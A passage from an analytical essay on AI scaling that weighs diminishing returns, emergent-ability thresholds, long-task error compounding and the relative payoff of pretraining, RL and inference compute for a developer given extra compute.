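Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, allowing a 5% chance of error. The expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which comes to 43 tokens for models trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and 62 for models trained with 10^25 and 10^26. They take the increase as a sign that models are becoming harder to tell apart. But 62 tokens is only a few sentences, so the difference is still easy to detect, at least for an observer who can see each model's probabilities.

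Their evidence from real models is mixed. The clearest convergence is in what users can buy. The gap between the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. However, a cheap model may owe its quality to an expensive training run or to distillation from a larger model, so falling prices are weak evidence of what a developer short of training compute can build.

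They had no good compute figures for training itself, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute. On that measure the gap looked constant or even widening, and they call the data inconclusive. A gap that is still open fits their prediction that the gap for 7-billion-parameter models will peak around 2027. But the gap in the price data was largest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the training model implies.

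### One or two points on MMLU-Pro

In the essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) drew a curve of MMLU-Pro scores against training compute. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. Shukla concluded that, at the upper end, another tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points.

The "1 to 2 points" figure covers a stretch of the curve where the slope changes a great deal. Shukla also puts the slope at about 12 points per tenfold rise in compute at 10^25 FLOP, 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. The 12-point slope can't hold for a full tenfold rise, because a curve at 90% with a ceiling near 95% has only about 5 points left to gain.

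Much of the flattening comes from two of Shukla's choices. Shukla tied an S-shaped curve, which has to level off somewhere, to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Shukla also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla law that is the exponent for model size alone, and the exponent for the amount of text is about 0.28. When a developer increases both in balance, *Small-Scale Experiments* gives a compute exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154, which is very close to Gundlach and colleagues' value. With 0.34, each tenfold increase in compute would remove 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, and the curve would reach its ceiling much sooner.

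The test's own ceiling may account for all of the small gain. Suppose capability rises by one unit on the logistic scale described earlier for each tenfold rise in compute. A model that starts at 50% then scores 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The gains fall from 23 points to about 1, although capability improves by the same amount each time.

The conversion also depends on where the ceiling is. If every question has a right answer that a model could find, going from 90% to 92% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 56%. If 5% of the questions are flawed and no model can get them right, the same two-point gain takes as much improvement as a gain of about 12 points in the middle of the range. A score near the top of a test is therefore poor evidence about returns to compute unless someone has checked how many of the questions are sound.

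At lower levels of compute, adding more still makes a large difference to MMLU-Pro scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of open models and estimated the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro. Models with 13 billion parameters could reach only about 52%, even in the latest period, and larger models kept a clear advantage. So MMLU-Pro scores flatten for models close to the maximum, but a developer with little compute may be well short of that point.

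Some error may be harder to remove. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) estimated how much error would remain, however far scaling went, in five series of models that handle both images and text. The remaining error averaged 15.5% on reasoning tasks and 7.3% on perception tasks. But the estimates varied widely. Ten were 20% or higher, while 26 were at most 1%. That variation suggests that the ceilings come from particular tasks, or from flaws in particular tests, more than from a general limit on what compute can achieve.

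### Whether pretraining has slowed

Claims that pretraining no longer brought worthwhile gains began well before these estimates. In November 2024, Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) relayed reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all seeing diminishing returns. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and was widely seen as disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that the era of progress through pretraining was ending.

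The loss law already includes diminishing returns, so they would not by themselves show that anything had changed. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* points out that a claim of diminishing returns becomes interesting only if models do worse than the known power laws predict. A developer whose models follow the law exactly can still disappoint its customers, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by an amount 30% smaller than the previous reduction.

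Evidence from late 2026 shows no such shortfall. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, examined MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for any one token. Microsoft trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On Microsoft's own test data, its models follow

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10^22)^(−0.177)

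Under this law, each tenfold rise in compute removes 33% of the reducible loss, slightly more than under the 2022 law, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute. Bu and colleagues combined the law with the shape of the smaller models' training curves and the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints. They forecast the large model's final loss to within 0.3%, even though its training run used about 130 times as much compute as the smaller ones.

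An error of 0.3% looks small partly because most of the loss is irreducible. It is about 2% of the reducible loss, roughly the error that misjudging compute by 13% would produce, but that is still a close match. The test has two weaknesses. Microsoft supplied the law for final losses, and if it included the large run when fitting that law, the last point was not a true forecast. Microsoft also repeated text to the same degree in small and large runs, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer runs short of new text and has to repeat text more.

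*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published the company's log-perplexity (another name for loss) on an internal test. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models less than 0.8, so loss has fallen more since GPT-4 than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute each model was trained with, so they can't tell how much of the drop came from scale and how much from better data and algorithms. The figures do show that text prediction didn't stop improving in 2024.

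### Whether a small cut in loss is a small gain

If the loss law still holds, the dispute is about how valuable further reductions in loss are. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that any measure with an upper limit must eventually flatten, but that many such measures have closely related ones with no upper limit.

Their example starts from the same law. If answering a question means getting many tokens right, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly the reducible loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Ten times the compute then cuts the error rate by 30%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that is a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which is within Shukla's range. But the logarithm of the error rate falls by the same amount with every tenfold rise in compute and never reaches a floor, so progress is steady on that measure even as gains in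 the share of correct answers shrink towards zero.

This largely reconciles the loss law with the log-linear index. The negative natural logarithm of the reducible loss rises by 0.155 × 2.303 = 0.36 for each tenfold rise in compute, at every scale. Returns can therefore look saturating in loss and log-linear in capability, with both measurements correct. Anyone arguing that a compute infusion adds less capability at larger scales has to show that the bounded measure is the one that matters for the task in question.

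For long tasks it probably isn't. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails if it makes a single mistake. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H, the length of task a model can finish, is 69 steps. Cutting the error rate by 30%, from 1% to 0.7%, raises H to 99 steps. An improvement of 0.3 percentage points on a short test therefore corresponds to a 43% increase in H.

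Sinha and colleagues also tested this on models. They gave the models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models nearly always got the first step right. They still failed on later turns, and even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the benefit of size didn't visibly shrink, though the researchers tested at most four sizes per family. Accuracy per step also fell as a model's own mistakes accumulated in the conversation, which the simple formula doesn't account for. Models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided that problem.

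The measured effect of compute on long tasks is larger than this argument requires. A 30% cut in error should let a model complete tasks 1.4 times as long, but Whitfill and colleagues found that tenfold compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. If their estimate is even roughly right, errors on the steps that matter fall faster than the average loss.

Reinforcement learning (RL) further weakens the link between loss and capability. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to all models approaching the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. They accept that RL and synthetic data change the target, and are unsure whether their model applies in those cases. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Between the earliest and latest periods they studied, the best score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics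 problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A ceiling on mathematics estimated from the early models would have been badly wrong. RL may have its own ceilings, but they cannot be estimated from the floor in the loss law.

Average loss can also hide a large gain in an important skill, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge with the example of elementary arithmetic. Suppose, using invented proportions, that one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0023, about a twentieth of what the law predicts for a tenfold rise in compute from 10^25 FLOP. In a policy context, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, similarly argues that a relatively small improvement in performance may unlock a valuable or dangerous capability.

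## The case that capabilities arrive at thresholds

Under threshold returns, the value of an infusion depends mainly on how far the developer is from the point where a new ability appears. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) reports that models in the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do almost no three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer at 3 × 10^21 FLOP that received a 3× infusion would have reached 9 × 10^21 FLOP and seen no change on this test. A 10× infusion would have taken it to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the skill appears. The 3× infusion would have been enough for a developer that started at 10^22 FLOP.

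A threshold can come from the model, the test or what people need. A model crosses an ability threshold when it gains a skill it lacked before. A scoring threshold comes from a test that gives credit only for completely correct answers. A usefulness threshold depends on what people need from the model. An employer can hand over a task only once a model is reliable enough, and an attacker gains little from a model that never finishes the attack.

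### The original observations

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, in which scores typically stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose well above it.

| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
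|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Solving mathematical word problems better by writing out the steps | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

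(LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. Researchers tested only a few sizes in each family, so the true rise may begin at somewhat lower compute than the table gives.)

The last row is the best historical case for a large infusion. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test in that row, even at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google later trained PaLM without the design change GPT-3's developers had suggested, and performance jumped between a version trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and one trained with about ten times that. GPT-3's results alone would have suggested that more compute didn't help.

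The location of a threshold also depends on how a developer trains its models. LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP to pass the arithmetic test that GPT-3 passed at 2 × 10^22, a fivefold gap that a 3× infusion would not cover. Training to follow written instructions made Google's smaller models worse and helped only at around 10^23 FLOP, but other researchers soon got the technique to work on smaller models of a different design. A threshold measured on one developer's models is therefore only a rough guide to where another developer's threshold will be.

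### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. It found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the whole answer exactly matches the correct one. The other gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. Under the first rule, a model can get steadily better at each digit of a sum and still score close to zero, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

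To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same model answers. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of giving credit only for perfect answers, GPT-3's multiplication and addition improved smoothly with size. When they added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original rule. LaMDA's apparent jumps in ability disappeared when they scored the probability it gave to the right answer. They also created an apparent jump on purpose by giving small image-recognition networks credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. The networks were improving smoothly but appeared to acquire the skill suddenly.

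Some jumps may also be luck. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families. These allow up to 88,000 combinations, and a few of those will look abrupt by chance.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling across models whose scores were still flat. So an infusion that leaves a score unchanged may still have produced real progress, which a finer measure would show. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the effect of a scoring rule had been easy to mistake for emergence, not that real emergence is impossible.

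### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Later work found jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a continuous error score all began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together.

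Most studies of scaling train one model at each size, so their results can't separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed.

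The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped at the size where successful runs began to outnumber unsuccessful ones. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule had not created the split.

They found the same split in a language model. They took Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions and others scored near zero. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned reliably from the same mixture. The skill was modest, since much of it was giving answers in the right format.

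The copies' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results did not. This is evidence against the rule, which *Small-Scale Experiments* takes from other research, that models with equal loss acquire the same capabilities. The rule may hold for most skills but fail near a threshold, where chance determines which runs succeed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for a cause of emergent capabilities. They studied Pythia, a public family of models with copies saved throughout training, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Every run at the two largest sizes learned it, while some runs at smaller sizes never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the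 right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 of the model's components from just after the leap and copied them into the version saved just before it, which gave the earlier version most of the ability. This is the best evidence for ability thresholds because changing the suspected cause produced the effect. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters and the skills were simple, so it remains unclear whether the abilities people now care about depend on a few such patterns.

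If luck matters near a threshold, an infusion improves the odds of acquiring a skill. A developer could also use a 3× infusion for three runs at the old size. If each run had a 30% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Frontier developers can rarely repeat their largest runs, but a developer that is far behind might repeat smaller ones.

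### How errors add up over a long task

Steady improvement can also produce a late rise in success without any sudden change in the model. The earlier formula for long tasks assumed that a single mistake ruins the task. If each of n steps fails with probability e, then

success = (1 − e)^n

When the per-step error rate e is small, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69 / e steps, so halving e doubles the length of task it can complete half the time.

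To apply this to an infusion, we need to know how compute changes e. One option is to assume that e falls as fast as the reducible loss, with the same exponent as the loss law. A 3× infusion then multiplies e by 0.84, and a 10× infusion multiplies it by 0.70. But the loss is an average over all text, and the steps that decide a task may improve faster or slower than that average. The last row of the table instead uses the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured for time horizons, where 10× the compute allows tasks 2.8 times as long.

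| Infusion | Error per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 500-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 3× | 0.84% | 92% | 43% | 1.4% | 82 |
| 10× | 0.70% | 93% | 50% | 3.0% | 99 |
| 10×, time-horizon slope | 0.35% | 97% | 70% | 17% | 197 |

With the loss exponent, a 10× infusion hardly changes the result on the 10-step task, but it more than quadruples the success rate on the 500-step task, from 0.7% to 3%. A tester could easily miss both gains. Ten attempts at the 500-step task have a 94% chance of producing no successes before the infusion and a 74% chance after it. The infusion may look worthless until a further gain makes success common enough to notice.

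The formula is a weaker argument for thresholds than it appears, because success rises slowly with compute. Going from 10% success to 90% requires the error rate to fall by a factor of ln(0.1) / ln(0.9), or about 22, however many steps the task has. Adding steps moves the rise to a higher level of compute but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic scale. With the loss exponent, a 22-fold reduction in errors requires 22^(1/0.155), or over 400 million, times as much compute. With the time-horizon slope, it requires about 900 times as much. Both are far more than a 10× infusion provides, so a sharp rise requires errors to fall faster than either rate, or something the formula leaves out.

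The calculation simplifies by assuming a constant, independent error rate and no corrections. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes build up even in larger models, unless the models reason before answering. They also measured how many additions a model could carry out in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six when answering directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

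If each model's error rate were constant, GPT-5's would be about 18 times lower than Gemini's on this task. Under the loss exponent, a gap that size would take more than 100 million times the compute, far more than could separate two leading models released in the same year. Differences in training or in the use of reasoning probably explain most of the gap. A new training method can therefore help a developer reach a threshold that it would not reach through a compute infusion alone.

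### When a gain becomes useful

Cybersecurity provides the clearest recent example of a usefulness threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. The later Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

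An average gain of six steps turned an attack that always failed into one that sometimes worked. The step-error formula roughly fits. If the steps come in order and are equally hard, the average number completed is p + p^2 + … + p^32, where p is the chance of getting a step right. At an average of 16 steps, 22% of attempts would reach the end, and at an average of 22, 46% would. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, perhaps because a few steps were much harder than the rest, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. A much harder step would make the threshold sharper than the formula predicts.

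It is unclear how much of the gain came from training compute, since the models may differ in many other ways. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the threshold for attacking a well-protected company could be much higher.

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangers have a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Most of the harm becomes possible once a model reaches that threshold, and further improvement adds less. A compute infusion that gets a developer past it would matter far more than the months of progress gained would suggest, and one that falls just short would matter less. Other harms have no such threshold, because an attacker with a better model can keep adding targets or working faster.

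In ordinary office work, usefulness seems to grow gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the answers of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. The workers rated 60% of the answers as good enough to use without edits, but only 27% as better than an average worker's. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If models succeeded on 60% of tasks of a given length, their predicted success rate on tasks that take a person ten times as long was about 53%.

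Mertens and colleagues also reanalysed METR's data, mostly on software and research tasks, and found a steeper decline. The same 60% success rate would fall to about 34% on tasks that take ten times as long. If those tasks have ten times as many steps, the step-error formula predicts 0.6^10, or 0.6%. Both datasets average over tasks of unequal difficulty, which flattens the decline, but the gap is so large that the formula probably describes most work poorly. Models may correct their mistakes, or long tasks may have fewer steps where an error makes the whole task fail than their length suggests.

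The comparison of model sizes gives even less support to the idea that compute unlocks long tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks and had only a modest advantage on long ones. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every length. But making models larger is only one way to use compute. The survey also gave all the information needed for each task, and its instructions asked for no more than 700 words, so it tested little of the sustained work in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows.

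An average over thousands of tasks would also look gradual if every task had a sharp threshold, as long as the thresholds lay at different levels of compute. Thresholds can also fit the log-linear index. If new skills arrive at an even rate for each tenfold rise in compute, the total follows a nearly straight line, even though each skill arrives suddenly. An infusion would then be worth about the expected number of months on average, but much more or less to someone who needs one particular skill.

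### Whether anyone can predict a threshold

A developer deciding how to spend a compute infusion would like to know which abilities it will bring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. Among the other 28, some showed sudden rises, while on others the models got worse with scale, got better and then worse, or had results that were noisy or showed no trend.

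Results also changed with the experimental set-up. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. A reading test that appeared to have no trend showed one when the models covered a wider range of losses. Some of the unpredictability may therefore come from too little data, which researchers could fix.

Scoring thresholds should be the easiest to predict. A developer can measure the probability of a right answer in small models, extrapolate it and estimate when larger models will start getting whole answers right. This can fail on long tasks, where a small mistake in the estimated error rate makes a large difference to the predicted success rate. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six tasks and found that it improved while scores stayed flat, but they could not use it to predict when the scores would rise.

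Ability thresholds are harder to forecast. Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast has to include both the chance that a run acquires the skill and how well a successful run performs. Estimating that chance takes many runs at each size, which nobody can afford at the frontier. Earlier research that they cite found that extra training on a specific task made the ability appear in smaller models. This cheaper approach could give a developer some warning of what a larger model will do without the extra training, but only for abilities the developer thinks to test.

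A developer behind the frontier has an advantage here, because others have already shown that the ability exists. If the ability appears at a known pretraining loss, the developer can use its own scaling law for loss to estimate how much compute it needs to reach that loss. It would have to measure the loss of its own model and of the model that has the ability on the same text, which is possible with openly released models but rarely with closed ones. Even then, the estimate may be wrong. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better, and later training with RL can add abilities that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

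Partial progress may be the most practical warning of dangerous capabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the latest models departed so far from AISI's earlier trends that forecasts became uncertain. But before any model had finished the 32-step attack, Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through it. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would have seen no progress, while the average number of steps completed showed that models were getting closer to finishing, though not which model would finish first.

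## The case that reinforcement learning and inference pay less than pretraining

The baseline of 8.4 months for a 10× infusion comes from models that Meta built mostly through pretraining. Developers now also use a lot of compute for RL and inference. If a tenfold increase in RL or inference compute adds less capability than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the value of an infusion depends on how the developer divides it among the three.

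RL probably adds less capability per unit of compute than pretraining because it gives the model less information to learn from. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In the usual form of RL for reasoning, the model writes a whole attempt, often thousands of tokens long, and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

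### From OpenAI's charts to three exponents

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published this essay in October 2025. It starts from two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. One plots the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord judged that both axes were logarithmic and covered about a hundredfold range. The estimate then takes four steps:

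1. With 100 times the inference compute, o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found similar climbs for an Anthropic model on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on a set of abstract puzzles.
2. With 100 times the RL compute, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the slope, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the RL compute.
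3. Ord cites Jones (2021) and Epoch AI for the estimate that 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the training compute. Three orders of magnitude of inference are then worth two of pretraining, which gives inference a relative exponent of 2/3.
4. An order of magnitude of RL is worth half an order of magnitude of inference, so the relative exponent of RL is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.

The second step involves some rounding. At 33 points per hundredfold rise, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the compute. But a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, supports the rounder figure of 10,000. In that chart, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute rose 10,000-fold.

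Scores can't go above 100%, so comparing the slopes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, is fairer. Inference added 1.39 log-odds per tenfold rise in compute. RL added 0.69 on the first chart and 0.76 on the later one, so the ratio of RL's slope to inference's is between 0.49 and 0.55, which is consistent with Ord's factor of one half.

Multiplying the baseline by each exponent gives the value of an infusion that goes entirely into one kind of compute:

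| Kind of compute | Relative exponent | 3× of that kind alone, months | 10× of that kind alone, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Inference | 2/3 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| RL | 1/3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The difference in compute between RL and pretraining grows quickly for larger gains. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimates that an equal improvement from RL alone would take a million times as much RL compute.

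### The exchange rate between training and inference

The third step of the estimate doesn't use OpenAI's charts, and the evidence for it is mixed. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces a set of estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who asked how much inference compute it takes to save a given amount of training compute. The answer depends on the technique:

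| Technique | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Inference needed (orders of magnitude) | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, with a cheap way to check them | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Many attempts, with an expensive way to check them | 1 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Tree search, which game-playing programs use to look ahead | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 |

These are maximum ranges, so a developer can't trade one kind of compute for the other indefinitely. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier essay by Ord, summarises the same research as an exponent between 0.5 and 1. Ord's later figure of 2/3 is in the lower half of that range.

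All of that research came before reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared how many tokens newer models needed to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which gives an exponent of 0.86. Ruiloba Portilla instead describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would give 0.71.

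Counting tokens instead of FLOP may also make inference look worse than it is, because a model with more training compute is usually larger and so uses more compute for each token. The difference in inference would be smaller in FLOP, which would make the exponent higher.

Extra inference doesn't help every model or task equally. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In every period studied, scores also stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, although that number has generally increased over time.

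Some of those plateaus may depend on how a developer uses the extra tokens. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares several methods, such as taking the most common answer from many attempts, using more than 30 billion tokens generated by eight open models. No method was best in every case, but for a given type of model, the best method's score kept rising with the compute budget.

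A developer can also plan its pretraining around inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the Chinchilla law with a model of repeated attempts. When a developer expects to make many attempts at each question, the best choice is a small model trained on far more text than would be optimal under the Chinchilla law alone. A small model uses less compute per attempt, so more attempts fit into the budget. The exchange rate between training and inference therefore depends partly on the kind of model the developer trained.

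Because Ord's RL exponent is the product of two ratios, an error in either one carries through to the months. This table gives the value of 10× RL compute for different combinations:

| Slope of RL relative to inference | Inference exponent 0.5 | Inference exponent 2/3 | Inference exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (OpenAI's charts) | 2.1 months | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 (an RL method with twice the slope) | 4.2 months | 5.6 months | 8.4 months |

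In the most favourable case, RL pays as well as pretraining. The least favourable case gives a quarter as much.

### Gains from RL that depend on longer reasoning

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches the model to use longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and measured how far the earlier model fell below that line.

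| Test | Gain at the same length, points | Gain from longer reasoning, points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the model used up to 30 times as many tokens. A developer does the RL training once but needs compute for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If the developer puts a whole infusion into RL and has no spare chips for inference, it may get only the gains in the first column.

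The RL exponent of 1/3 may also be too high. If o1's reasoning grew longer as its RL training continued, some of the gain on OpenAI's RL chart came from extra inference. Adding the full value of extra RL to the full value of extra inference would then count that gain twice.

However, RL doesn't always lead to longer answers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes an RL method that rewards correct answers but penalises long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

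### Why the starting share matters

Ord's exponents describe what happens when one kind of compute rises tenfold. A developer whose total compute rises tenfold can increase one kind by much more than that if it starts from a low level. Suppose that gains from pretraining and RL add up in logarithms:

capability = constant + k × [ln(P) + r × ln(R)]

Let P be pretraining compute, R be RL compute, r be the relative exponent of RL and k be a constant. Moving a small unit of compute from pretraining to RL loses k / P and gains k × r / R. The best split makes these equal, so R / P = r. If r is 1/3, a developer should put 75% of its training compute into pretraining and 25% into RL. Epoch AI derived the same rule for dividing compute between training and inference.

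With the baseline slope and frontier pace, each unit of the natural logarithm of pretraining compute is worth 12 × 0.168 / 0.55 = 3.67 months. The value of an infusion is then

months = 3.67 × [ln(P₁ / P₀) + (1/3) × ln(R₁ / R₀)]

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Take a developer with 100 units of training compute, of which 99 go to pretraining and 1 to RL. A 10× infusion gives it 1,000 units, which it splits 750 to 250. Pretraining rises 7.6-fold and RL rises 250-fold:

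3.67 × [ln(750 / 99) + (1/3) × ln(250 / 1)] = 3.67 × (2.03 + 1.84) = 14.2 months

A developer that already splits its compute 75 to 25 can only raise both tenfold:

3.67 × [ln(10) + (1/3) × ln(10)] = 3.67 × (2.30 + 0.77) = 11.3 months

Both results are higher than the baseline because RL now adds to the gain from pretraining.

| RL share before the infusion | 3×, best split | 10×, best split | 10×, all new compute in pretraining | 10×, all new compute in RL |
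|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 months | 14.2 months | 8.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 25% | 5.4 months | 11.3 months | 9.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 11.9 months | 10.8 months | 3.6 months |

For a developer that starts at 1%, putting all the new compute into RL works almost as well as putting it all into pretraining, even though RL's exponent is a third as large. For a developer that starts at 25%, it works less than half as well.

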